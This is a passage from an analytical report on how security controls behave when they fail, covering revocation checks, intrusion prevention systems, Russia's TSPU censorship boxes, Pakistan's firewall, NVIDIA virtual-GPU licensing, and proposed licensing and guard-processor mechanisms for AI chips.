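This choice now also arises in programs other than browsers. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026) describes software that makes CRLite data available to other programs on Ubuntu Linux and fetches updates every two hours. One of its components has settings for what to do when the data is missing or doesn't cover a certificate. By default, a software library documented on codebrowser.dev rejects a certificate whose status it cannot determine, but does not reject one merely because the revocation list is overdue for replacement.

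Whether a program accepts an unknown revocation status matters even when no server is down. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0049* (2026) records a bug in a certificate-checking library that could make programs accept revoked certificates if their developers had chosen to allow an unknown status. According to the advisory, the bug is likely to do little harm because an attacker would have to compromise a certificate authority (CA) to trigger it.

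### Forced failure in network security

The thief in the café causes a forced failure, an idea that in network security predates Langley's post. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied intrusion detection systems that work like the sensor behind a passive tap and therefore always fail open. An attacker who crashes or overloads such a system can then attack the rest of the network without that system detecting the attack.

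Ptacek and Newsham expected a smart intruder to attack the detection system first, by disabling it or feeding it false information. They tested four of the most popular commercial products and found all four vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. They warned that an attacker who can crash a fail-open firewall can bypass it entirely, and wrote that good firewalls fail closed.

More recent equipment has the same weakness. In November 2022, Cisco (2022) disclosed flaws that let an outsider restart Snort, its firewalls' inspection program, by sending it certain traffic. With the preserve-connection setting on, as it is by default, the firewall let open connections continue without inspection during the restart and dropped new ones. This setting is separate from Snort Fail Open. An attacker with an open connection could send malicious content into the network during the restart.

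Cisco released a fix and also offered a workaround, which was to exempt the affected type of traffic from inspection. The workaround prevents the crash but permanently leaves that traffic uninspected. It may still be the better choice if outsiders could otherwise switch off all inspection.

Such flaws keep appearing. In March 2026, Cisco (2026) disclosed five more that could let an outsider restart Snort and interrupt inspection.

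### Telling an attack from a fault

Cisco knew of no malicious use of any of these flaws. Its engineers found the 2022 flaws, and two of the five from 2026, while handling customer support cases. Presumably a customer had reported a firewall that kept restarting. An exploitable flaw can therefore also show up as an ordinary fault, and engineers can't tell from the restart alone whether an attacker caused it.

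An operator can start by checking whether the CA's server also fails elsewhere. If it is down for everyone, the cause is probably at the CA, but if only one café's customers cannot reach it, someone may be blocking it there. The comparison needs several networks in the same region, because real outages can also be local. In the 2018 measurements, nine servers run by the CA DigiCert failed for five hours when queried from Seoul but worked from the other five locations. A company whose equipment cannot reach a licence server has the same difficulty telling a local outage from blocking.

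When an IPS crashes, the most useful evidence is the traffic that arrived just before. If the same packets also crash a spare device in a laboratory, the operator knows they caused the failure, but not whether anyone intended it. Repeated crashes after traffic from the same source make intent more likely. A failed power supply, or a crash on every device that took the same update, points to an accident.

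Timing can also be strong evidence. An IPS that is out of action for 4 hours a year is down 0.046% of the time. If a company finds three intrusion attempts in a year and one falls within a lapse, the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 730. To do this calculation, the company needs a record of attacks during lapses. The IPS cannot supply one, but a separate tap that stores a copy of the traffic can, unless the same attack disables it too.

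All this takes hours or days, while a browser or an IPS has to act within seconds. The operator therefore has to choose the setting in advance, guided by the break-even probability, but can use the evidence to change it later. A company might let its IPS fail open after one unexplained crash but make it fail closed after a second crash within the hour. An attacker would then get only one short gap, but could cut the company's connection by causing another crash.

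## Filtering boxes that governments place in operators' networks

A company that sets its IPS to fail closed bears the outages itself. Russian internet providers have to send their customers' traffic through TSPU (from the Russian for "technical means of countering threats"), filtering devices that they did not choose and cannot configure. The state wants the filtering, but the provider loses business if a device stops the traffic.

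### Who owns and runs the boxes

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that a 2019 Russian law requires every provider to install TSPU equipment, which the state distributes and controls. Mass installation began in 2020, according to Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, operates the boxes remotely. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports that providers have no control over them.

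Much of what outsiders know about the boxes comes from *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022), which measured their behaviour from three home connections in Russia and from machines abroad. A Russian company, RDP.RU, makes the boxes, and Roskomnadzor tells providers where to put them. Every blocking method the researchers saw dropped or altered packets, so the boxes are inline. China's national firewall works more like the sensor behind a passive tap.

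The boxes sit close to customers. On all three home connections, the researchers found a box within the first three hops (steps from one router to the next). Scanning from abroad, they found signs of TSPU in front of about a million of the 4 million Russian endpoints they tested, spread over 650 networks. A box that breaks therefore usually affects one provider or part of one. But some small providers rely on a box at the larger company that connects them to the internet. In the city of Tyumen, for example, boxes inside Rostelecom filtered traffic for several small providers.

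Before TSPU, the state gave providers a list of banned sites and left the blocking to them, but their blocking was patchy. When Xue and colleagues tested 10,000 sites recently added to the list, Rostelecom's own block pages covered 1,302 and those of OBIT, another provider, covered 3,943. The TSPU boxes blocked the same 9,655 sites in all three networks. Providers had little to gain from blocking thoroughly, which may be why the state took over the job.

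The state also pays for the system. *На оборудование для блокировок интернета денег не пожалели. Бюджет увеличен вдвое* (2026), a report on the draft budget by the Russian technology site CNews, puts spending for 2027–29 at almost 60 billion roubles, up from an earlier plan of 32 billion. The company that integrates the system belongs to Rostelecom and is buying servers worth 1.31 billion roubles, according to CNews' *Компания, отвечающая за блокировки Рунета, готовится к расширению* (2026). Rostelecom therefore earns money from the boxes, although they are also a risk to its service.

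### The legal rules for a failed box

Russia regulates what happens when a box fails. The rules are in Decree No. 1667, the Russian government's *Об утверждении Правил централизованного управления сетью связи общего пользования* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026 and governs the central management of the public network. What a provider may do depends on the fault:

- If the box stops passing traffic, the provider may route around it after posting a notice in its account on Roskomnadzor's website.
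- If the box passes traffic but performs worse than its design documents specify, the provider must post a notice and wait for an instruction from Roskomnadzor.
- If the box blocks lawful sites, the provider must likewise post a notice and wait.

Roskomnadzor has 24 hours to review a notice. If it confirms a malfunction, it must arrange the repair immediately. Once the box works again, or if Roskomnadzor finds that the box never stopped passing traffic, the agency orders the provider to send traffic back through the box.

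A dead box therefore fails open by law, but only after someone at the provider notices the fault, posts the notice and changes the route. A hardware bypass or a bypass switch would let traffic past the box in seconds, but the decree does not mention either, and the measurements by Xue and colleagues do not show whether the installations include one. Without such equipment, a dead box would cut customers off until the provider's staff rerouted the traffic.

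A box that only slows traffic is worse for the provider in one respect, because Roskomnadzor makes the decision. The provider can also file a formal complaint about the box's effect on its network. Roskomnadzor then has 2 working days to pass the complaint to a commission, the commission has 20 to consider it, and Roskomnadzor has another 2 to send out the decision, for a total of nearly five weeks.

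Central control is another risk because one bad command could reach boxes across the country, much as a bad configuration file reached Cloudflare's servers. Under the decree, Roskomnadzor may consult an expert commission if its use of the boxes could disrupt the internet, but it does not have to.

### Providers that route around a working box

A provider whose customers want YouTube has a reason to bypass a filtering box even when the box is working. In March 2026, Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun convicting providers for letting traffic bypass TSPU. Mediazona could not establish whether the providers had done so to please customers or through incompetence. The courts convicted and fined every provider in the recorded verdicts. Breaking the rules on managing the boxes can also bring criminal liability, which *Violating the Rules of Centralized Management of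 Technical Means* (Russkevich, 2023) discusses.

The evidence in these cases came from a test similar to Gigamon's negative heartbeat. A Roskomnadzor monitoring centre tried to open a blocked site, usually YouTube, through the provider's network. If the site opened, the centre checked the box for a record of the connection. A record meant that the traffic had reached the box and the box had failed to block it. If there was no record, the traffic had presumably bypassed the box, and the centre wrote a report on the provider.

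A box that had lost power would leave no record either, so the notice that the decree requires also gives the provider evidence that the box it bypassed was broken.

### Measured failures and overload

Xue and colleagues also sent requests that the boxes should have blocked, repeated the test at different times of day, and counted the share that got through. This failure rate was low on Rostelecom and OBIT, where the traffic crossed more than one box, and higher on a third provider, ER-Telecom. A request that crosses two boxes gets through only if both miss it, so the table also gives the square of ER-Telecom's failure rate, which is the rate to expect from two such boxes that fail independently.

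| Blocking method | ER-Telecom | Expected with two such boxes | Rostelecom | OBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By site name, after a few packets | 1.76% | 0.031% | 0.0025% | 0.005% |
| By site name, backup method | 2.19% | 0.048% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| By protocol (QUIC, used by many websites) | 0.93% | 0.009% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| By network address | 0.045% | 0.00002% | 0.00% | 0.02% |

The extra box generally helps, but sometimes by less than it would if the boxes failed independently. Rostelecom's rate for the backup method is more than five times the figure expected with independent failures. One possible reason is that the second box on its path receives only outgoing traffic, which the researchers say can cause a box to miss things. Two boxes of the same make may also fail from the same cause.

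These figures measure requests that the filter failed to block in 2022. They do not measure how often a box broke down, or how many customers lost their connection when one did, because a fault that stopped traffic would not count as a missed block.

In March 2026, a telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant that the boxes could not always handle the volume of traffic, so blocked sites sometimes opened. Mediazona, which relayed the report, adds that the government plans to spend about $186 million to raise capacity two and a half times by 2030, to 954 terabits per second. That implies a capacity of about 380 terabits per second at the time of the report.

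If the source is right, at least some overloaded boxes fail open. A box that dropped its excess traffic, as Cisco's firewalls do by default when Snort is busy, would make lawful sites slow or unreachable but would not open banned ones. It is unclear from the account whether the boxes pass the excess themselves, a separate device diverts it, or providers reroute it. The government's remedy is to buy more capacity, which reduces missed blocks without disrupting customers' service.

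### Why a government might accept failing open

A state that imposes a filter seems to have an incentive to make it fail closed, since others suffer the outage. A company that holds other people's data is biased toward failing open, since others bear much of the harm from an intrusion.

Suppose a box that failed closed would cut off 200,000 customers and cost them and their provider $500,000 an hour. A government that bore none of this cost would want the box to fail closed even if it valued the filtering only slightly. If it bore a tenth of the cost, through lost taxes and public anger, it would want the box to fail closed only if an hour of filtering those customers were worth more than $50,000 to it.

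If a TSPU box fails and cuts off service, the public is likely to be angry at the government, because the government owns the box. When providers blocked sites with their own equipment, customers who lost service could reasonably blame the provider. Now the provider can truthfully tell them that the state supplied the box and that nobody at the company can change its settings. If many boxes failed at once, the government would be the obvious one to blame. A government that required a licence check in AI chips would be open to similar blame if the licence server failed.

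The state also loses little when one box lets traffic through for an hour. Much of the blocking works by making banned sites too unreliable to bother with, and a customer who reaches one during the lapse may find it blocked again the next day. An hour of open communication could matter far more during a protest or an attempted coup.

The decree fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because it gives no reason for letting providers bypass a failed box. It lists access to banned information as a threat to the network, alongside accidents and overloads that leave people without service or unable to call the emergency services. The government may simply want people to be able to make those calls when a box fails.

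### Outages that the authorities chose

Russia's recent record counts against the idea that governments avoid outages for fear of blame. The authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet across the country, citing Ukrainian drone attacks. In some cities, shops stopped taking cards and people could not order taxis. In March 2026, central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks. According to reporting cited by Mediazona, the FSB, the security service, gave operators lists of base stations to disable. A month earlier, parliament had approved a bill letting the FSB demand such shutdowns, after removing the requirement of a security threat.

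The authorities have also accepted disruption from filtering. Telegram, a messaging service, had more than 94 million users in Russia in early 2026, and in the first ten days of April its availability over ordinary connections fell to 5%, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. CNews' *Удар по своим. Блокировки VPN уничтожают российскую ИТ-отрасль* (2026) reports that tighter blocking was hurting Russia's software industry because programmers could not reach foreign code repositories. In 2018, however, Roskomnadzor tried to block Telegram by blacklisting millions of addresses belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon, disrupted unrelated services, and gave up.

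So the Russian government will tolerate a great deal of disruption when it gets something in return. Officials can state a shutdown's purpose, choose where and when it happens, and make exceptions. Since September 2025, services on an approved list have been supposed to stay available during mobile shutdowns. The list started with 57 websites, including major banks and the government's services portal. If a filtering box failed and blocked all traffic on a home connection, it would cut off the banks and the portal too, at an unplanned time and with no benefit to the state.

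Fear of blame is therefore probably a weaker restraint than it seems, and the low value of an hour's filtering may matter more. A government that needed the filter badly enough could also change the fail-open setting. Roskomnadzor can already give providers binding instructions on how to route traffic, and in a crisis it might prefer no connection to an unfiltered one.

### Pakistan's firewall and its suppliers

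Pakistan also has a national firewall, the Web Monitoring System. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) covers a year-long investigation into the firewall and a separate phone and internet interception system. Sandvine, a Canadian company now called AppLogic Networks, supplied the technology for the first version, installed in 2018. After Sandvine pulled out in 2023, the Chinese company Geedge Networks provided a new version, using components from Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France, according to The Statesman's *Pakistan employs Chinese firewall and phone-tapping to spy on citizens*. JURIST's *Investigation ties foreign companies to Pakistan mass surveillance system* (2025) reports that Niagara supplied hardware and that the firewall can block millions of internet sessions at once.

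The published findings do not establish that Pakistan's firewall fails open. They identify Niagara, which makes bypass switches, as a supplier, but do not document a bypass switch in the firewall or its configuration. Niagara also sells equipment that copies traffic to monitoring tools, and many bypass switches can be set to block traffic on failure.

The Niagara equipment may not all have gone into the firewall. Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*, a set of slides for a meeting of internet engineers, mentions a single shipment of Niagara equipment under the interception system. That system could work from a copy of the traffic, in which case it would need no bypass.

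The Tribune reports that Niagara was one of only two companies, out of 20, that answered Amnesty's questions in full. Pakistan's government did not reply. Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* quotes Amnesty's definition of internet censorship, which includes shutting the internet down altogether. A dead connection in Pakistan could therefore mean either that the firewall had failed closed or that officials had ordered a shutdown, so news of an outage would not show how the firewall fails. Better evidence would be a list of the installed models with their settings, or measurements of whether banned sites opened during a known firewall fault.

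## Licences that expire: virtual GPUs today and AI chips in proposals

A broken filtering box affects traffic at once, but a machine that depends on a licence server can keep working after the server breaks because it still holds the last licence it obtained. During this grace period, which can last days or weeks, a control that will eventually stop the machine can look like one that fails open. Licences of this kind already govern some uses of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Several researchers have proposed a stricter version for the most powerful AI chips.

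### How a virtual GPU obtains its licence

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, sells software that divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. A company might use it to give its staff remote desktops with fast graphics. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes the licensing process for releases 16.0 to 16.14:

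1. When a virtual machine starts, it asks a licence server for a licence. The server lends it one from the pool that the company has bought.
2. The licence lasts one day by default. An administrator can choose any period from 10 minutes to 10,080 minutes, or 7 days.
3. When the period ends, the machine must obtain a new licence.
4. When the machine shuts down, it returns its licence to the pool.

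Once it has started, a machine can run for up to a day without reaching the server, after which the user sees a warning that the licence has expired. A machine that cannot get a licence at all still starts at full speed, then slows down in stages:

| Time since the machine started | Graphics | Calculations through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
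| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stop working |

The design is fail-degraded for the first day. After that it is fail-closed for calculations, while graphics continue at reduced performance. The machine keeps requesting a licence, every 12 to 18 seconds in one of NVIDIA's sample logs, and returns to full speed when it gets one, though some applications may need a restart.

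With the default settings, a machine that obtained its licence just before the server failed can therefore work normally until the next day, while an identical machine that restarts during the outage can do so for only 20 minutes. Restarting, which is many people's first response to a computer problem, could make things worse here.

Another edition of NVIDIA's guide lists the same 20-minute and 24-hour stages, range of licence periods and one-day offline limit. NVIDIA's documentation for release 21, updated in November 2026, still includes a client licensing guide, but the limits may differ.

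For some uses, NVIDIA relies on the contract alone to enforce licensing. The customer has to buy licences, but the software never requests one from a server, and its status command reports the product as licensed regardless. These machines have no technical licence control, so a server failure doesn't affect them.

### Servers on the customer's premises

A company can get licences from a server that NVIDIA hosts or run its own. The company's own server has no connection to NVIDIA, so an administrator downloads licences from NVIDIA's website and uploads them by hand. In the guide to version 3.6.1 of its licensing system, NVIDIA describes clusters of up to nine such servers, in which a backup takes over if the main server fails. The cluster switches to the backup if too many real licence requests fail, even when the main server still responds to simple tests, a fault that an ordinary heartbeat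 packet would miss. A machine with no network connection can instead read its licence from a file on its disk.

The hosted service seems reliable. A status page from NVIDIA (2025) showed 100% uptime for the 90 days to 19 April 2025, but that period is too short to show much about rare outages.

Since version 3.4, the file that authorises a company's own licence server has been valid for three years from the day of download. If NVIDIA stopped licensing that company, the server could presumably keep renewing one-day licences until the file expired. A vendor collecting fees can tolerate that risk, but a government that wanted to stop an AI chip within days would need a licence server that the chip's owner did not control.

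### When the server refuses a legitimate user

Licence systems also block customers who have paid. In its notes for release 19, NVIDIA explains that a machine cannot get a licence if its clock differs from the server's by more than 10 minutes, often because one of them has not adjusted for daylight saving time. The rule is apparently meant to stop users from prolonging a licence by turning back the clock.

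A virtual machine that loses power without shutting down properly keeps its licence checked out for seven days, so a company that often creates and discards test machines can run out of licences. NVIDIA (2025) recommends a shorter licence period, which returns licences to the pool sooner but also shortens the time each machine can keep its licence without contacting the server.

A server that responds incorrectly can do more harm than one that doesn't respond. In August 2007, Microsoft's Windows Genuine Advantage programme, which checked whether copies of Windows were legitimate, rejected thousands of legitimate copies. Microsoft's *So what happened?* traces the fault to unfinished code that someone accidentally sent to the live servers. The servers had not yet received a related change to product key encryption, so they declined valid requests.

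Engineers restored the old code in less than 30 minutes. That fixed activation, but validation, which checks whether an installed copy is genuine, kept rejecting customers. Microsoft expected the repair to fix both and lacked the monitoring to see that it hadn't. According to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007), validation failed for nearly 20 hours, from about 3:30 pm Pacific time on Friday until 11:15 am on Saturday, and fewer than 12,000 computers were affected worldwide.

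Microsoft had designed the check to fail open, so every copy of Windows would pass if the servers were down. But the servers were running and returned failed results. One reader who commented on Microsoft's explanation asked why the engineers hadn't disconnected the servers while they worked, since every customer would then have passed.

The rejected computers kept running and still received security updates, but they lost some visual effects and optional updates. Their built-in security program still found every threat but removed only the severe ones. Even this mild penalty did some damage, because a message on the screen told owners that their copy was not genuine. A software developer in Germany commented that the message had led to a family row in which a son and a daughter's friend were accused of stealing the licence key. A similar fault had labelled genuine copies as pirated the year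 before (The Register, 2007).

Another commenter asked Microsoft for a grace period, so that a failed check would have no effect until the company had time to correct its mistakes.

### Offline licensing for AI chips

Offline licensing is a proposed control under which an AI chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and each licence covers a set amount of use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs it. A smuggled or stolen chip would stop working when its licence ran out. A regulator could also stop chips in known data centres by issuing no more licences.

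The process has six steps:

1. Chip identity: each chip has a unique device ID that is very hard to change. The owner reads the IDs and sends them to the regulator, in the simplest version by email.
2. Signed licence: if the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip containing the device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. It signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can detect a forged or altered licence.
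3. Check: when the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine. It then looks for a licence with its own device ID, a valid signature, a sensible allowance and a licence ID higher than any it has already used.
4. Protection against reuse: the chip records the new licence ID in secure memory. If the owner loads the same file again, its ID is no longer higher than the last one on record, and the chip rejects it.
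5. Countdown: the chip adds the allowance to a meter and subtracts clock cycles as it runs.
6. Stop at zero: the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and refuses all computation until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, it would last

10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days

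"Offline" means that the chip needs no network connection, since the owner can bring it the licence file by any route. The design is fail-closed, so a chip stops when its metered allowance runs out, whatever the reason. Microsoft's check, by contrast, treated customers as properly licensed when its servers were down.

Petrie lists the hardware features that would make the design hard to defeat and rates their importance:

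| Hardware feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Block altered firmware, and older firmware that lacks the licence check | High |
| Memory that the owner cannot easily change | Hold the device ID and the record of used licences | High |
| Attestation, a signed report from the chip about itself | Show the regulator which firmware the chip accepts and which licences it has used | Medium |
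| Several meters | Expose tampering with one of them, because the readings disagree | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper proofing | Reveal a physical attack or destroy the chip during one | Medium |

Petrie concludes from public documentation that NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip already has the features rated high. It is less clear how much protected memory the chip has to spare. The chip could record used licences in eFuses, microscopic fuses that it can burn but not restore, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds may be free. Limited memory favours long licences, because if each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with 30-day licences but only 100 days with one-day licences.

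Switching off a chip wipes out the rest of its current licence unless the chip has secure memory in which to save its meter, so a power cut across a data centre could end every chip's licence at once. Chips with a spare licence in memory would restart, and the others would have to wait for new ones. For chips with no secure memory, Petrie suggests that each request a fresh authorisation whenever it starts. If the power failed during a licensing outage, these chips could not restart until the outage ended.

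### The grace-period trade-off

Suppose a chip's licence covers 30 days of continuous use and the regulator tops it up to 30 days every 20 days. At worst, the licence server breaks down just before a top-up, when the chip has 10 days left, so the chip keeps running through any outage of up to 10 days. But if the regulator decides to withhold renewal just after a top-up, the chip keeps running for 30 days.

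Let L be the length of the licence and R the time between renewals. Then

outage that the chip always survives = L − R = 30 − 20 = 10 days

longest use after a refusal = L = 30 days

If R stays the same, each day added to the licence protects honest owners from one more day of outage and delays enforcement by a day. The chip can't distinguish a broken server from a regulator's refusal, because no licence arrives in either case.

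More frequent renewal improves the bargain without removing it:

| Licence length | Time between renewals | Outage always survived | Longest use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 20 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 11 days | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days |
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |

An 11-day licence renewed daily gives owners the same 10-day protection against outages as the 30-day licence and cuts the longest delay by 19 days. But a chip that can keep running through a 10-day outage can also run for at least 10 days after a refusal, however often the regulator renews its licence. Daily renewal also requires daily contact between the regulator and hundreds of thousands of chips, and might use up a chip's fuses within months.

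In Petrie's design, a new licence adds to whatever allowance is left, so the regulator must issue only enough to replace what the chip has used, rather than a full licence each time. If an owner received a full 30-day licence every 20 days, they would gain 10 spare days with each one, and after a year the chip could run for about six months longer than the regulator intended. Owners could also save up unused licence files, so Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

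How much a 30-day delay matters depends on what the control is for. A smuggled chip might otherwise run for five years, so 30 days is less than 2% of its working life. The delay matters more when a regulator has just discovered a dangerous training run and wants to stop it. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, they complete about 10²⁶ operations in the 30 days before they stop. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than that (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Even the 11-day licence would allow more than a third as much.

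A smuggler gains nothing by blocking the connection to the licence server, unlike the thief in the café who blocks a browser's revocation check. Forcing a failure instead helps an attacker who wants chips to stop, such as an extortionist or a hostile state. With a 10-day margin, that attacker would have to keep the server down for more than 10 days to be sure of stopping any chips.

The same margin would easily have covered Microsoft's 20-hour fault, if someone had noticed the refusals. A chip that reports a failed renewal on day 20 gives its owner 10 days to complain, but if it reports nothing, the owner learns of the problem only when the meter reaches zero and the chip stops.

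### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

O'Gara and colleagues describe a fail-degraded variant in which a chip without a licence may "operate only at a reduced capacity". The design combines licences, usage meters, and throttling actions that restrict what an unlicensed chip can do. A manufacturer could throttle everything or only one function, such as transfers to and from memory. Intel already applies a related principle in Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock processor functions by buying a licence.

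Throttling all unlicensed chips equally is a fairly poor compromise. If they run at 10% speed, an honest owner whose licences lapse for five days loses four and a half days' work instead of five, though the owner could keep the most urgent services running. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have the equivalent of 1,000 licensed ones for as long as the hardware lasted.

Throttling the links between chips looks more promising. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small model can answer questions on a single chip. A hospital could therefore keep running a small model during a licensing outage, while a smuggler would struggle to train a large one. The method is imprecise, because many large models also need several chips to answer a question. O'Gara and colleagues add that researchers still have to work out how owners might get around throttling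 on current chips, and how to prevent it.

A manufacturer could combine throttling with a grace period, much as NVIDIA does with virtual GPUs. In the 30-day example, the chip could lose its fast links when its renewal was 10 days late and stop completely 20 days later. Honest owners would have a month to fix a licensing problem, with reduced service for the last 20 days. A smuggler would still get at most 30 days of full-speed use after a refusal, plus 20 days of restricted use.

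### Who issues the licences

Petrie argues that chip manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. A manufacturer might approve a questionable customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. The manufacturer could still distribute licences from its existing servers after the regulator had signed them.

This division also allows some backups that add almost no risk. A licence is a signed file that works on only one chip, so if the manufacturer's server fails, the regulator can safely send the same files through a second company or by email. Backup signers are riskier, because anyone who steals a signing key can create licences for every chip that accepts it.

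Petrie suggests that several regulators might have to sign each licence, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Suppose there are three issuers, each available 99% of the time, and their failures are independent:

| Signatures required | Share of time that owners can get a licence | Keys a thief must steal | Issuers that must refuse in order to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9999% | 1 | 3 |
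| Any two of three | 99.97% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 97.03% | 3 | 1 |

If all three have to sign, licences are unavailable for about 11 days a year. This would rarely affect chips with a 10-day margin unless most of those days came in a single outage. The last column is a bigger concern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with verification systems that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With offline licensing, however, parties enforce rules by not signing. Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge, but it also means fewer parties are needed to shut the chips down. If all three must sign, any one of them can do it alone. Requiring two of the three signatures is a reasonable compromise, since a single issuer that breaks down, loses its key or turns hostile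 can neither license a chip nor stop one.

The regulator might also prepare emergency licences for long outages. If owners held them, they would only lengthen the grace period. A separate body could instead hold a signed 10-day licence for each chip and release it when the ordinary server has been down for a week. An owner who wrongly obtained one after a refusal could run the chip for 40 days instead of 30. An owner who could obtain a new one whenever the last ran out would need only 37 a year to run the chip permanently without approval.

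Such a bypass could develop gradually. The first emergency licences would cover real outages, but later ones might cover a missing form, a dispute about an inspection or a training run with two days left. Pressure to keep chips running would push the issuer toward approving requests, especially if it had recently stopped a hospital's chips by mistake.

The chip could enforce a limit itself if emergency licences carried a distinct mark. Its firmware could accept one and then refuse any more until the chip had used an ordinary licence, which would cap the total at 40 days. Publishing a count of emergency licences would also help outsiders see whether they had become routine.

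### Objections and replies

One objection to offline licensing is that it gives regulators too much power. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that officials who can see and restrict what chips do might obstruct legitimate business or infringe personal freedoms. Besides proposing shared control over enforcement, supporters usually reply that the rules would cover very little hardware, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This answers the worry about ordinary people's laptops, but it does less for a company whose whole business runs on those chips, or for a country that imports them and depends on a foreign regulator to keep them running.

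Chip owners may also object to the disruption. Petrie expects the burden to be light, because owners would report only occasionally and could automate most of the work. Most of them are large companies, and Petrie thinks they would probably prefer licences to a system that let regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. Reliability is harder to promise, because in Petrie's design disagreement between a chip's meters would trigger a penalty, such as the loss of its remaining allowance, so a faulty meter could stop an honest owner's chip. If that happened to each chip once a century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly three such stops a day, and any of them could interrupt a training run. O'Gara and colleagues accept that designers will have to show that false alerts are rare enough for large clusters. NVIDIA opposes any kill switch in its chips.

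Petrie suggests that, in return, governments could let manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out. O'Gara and colleagues see similar potential but warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing any controls.

Chips already in use would need an update to add licensing, and their number grows every month that no licensing system exists. An owner with something to hide will not volunteer for the update. Petrie proposes requiring it by law where possible, or otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These incentives would work on a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but they would probably do nothing about chips that smugglers have already taken abroad.

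Determined owners could also attack the mechanism. A flaw in one signed version of the firmware could unlock every chip that still accepts that version, and thorough testing before release reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat a firmware-only design, but argues that they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The firmware version would therefore be most useful against owners who cannot afford such attacks or fear discovery in an inspection, and least useful against a government with its own chip laboratories. In 2024, Petrie estimated that manufacturers could deploy the firmware version within a year and follow it with more secure hardware in two to four years.

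## A guard processor on an AI chip's only data path

An offline licence limits how long an AI chip can run, but not what its owner computes with it. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would add a second processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. In the strictest version, all data and instructions must pass through this guard to reach the chip, just as all traffic on a link passes through an inline IPS. If the guard breaks, the chip receives no data or instructions. In a large cluster, thousands of other chips may then have to wait for that chip.

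### The parts of a flexHEG device

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three main parts:

- Guarantee processor: a small processor, preferably with a published design that outsiders can audit. It checks the AI chip's work against the rules, and can sign a certificate that a workload complied without revealing the details.
- Secure enclosure: a casing around the AI chip and the guarantee processor that either shows signs of tampering afterwards or responds to tampering at once.
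- Interlock: a component on the chip's data path, which lets the guarantee processor see whatever enters or leaves the chip and block it if necessary.

An earlier outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), includes an interlock that makes instructions pass through a "compliance processor" before the main chip can load them.

A guarantee processor can also work without an interlock. One prototype measures the chip's power consumption in detail, which can help identify what type of work the chip is doing. Like the sensor behind a passive tap, such a device can break without stopping the chip. But it can't block anything by itself, and an attacker may find it easier to feed it false readings.

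*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also describes a guard that enforces no rules and only produces signed records, so that a company or country can prove afterwards what its chips did. This guard would never block data deliberately, but it would still stop the data if it broke down, because the data's only path runs through it.

### How guards count a training run's operations

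Suppose the rule is that no one may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. No single chip comes close to that number, so the guards have to combine their counts. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each interlock sets its count to zero.
2. Each interlock counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data, with a count for each.
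4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the total reaches the limit, the guards block further work on that model.

The log's separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a log, it gets the correct 3,000. A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

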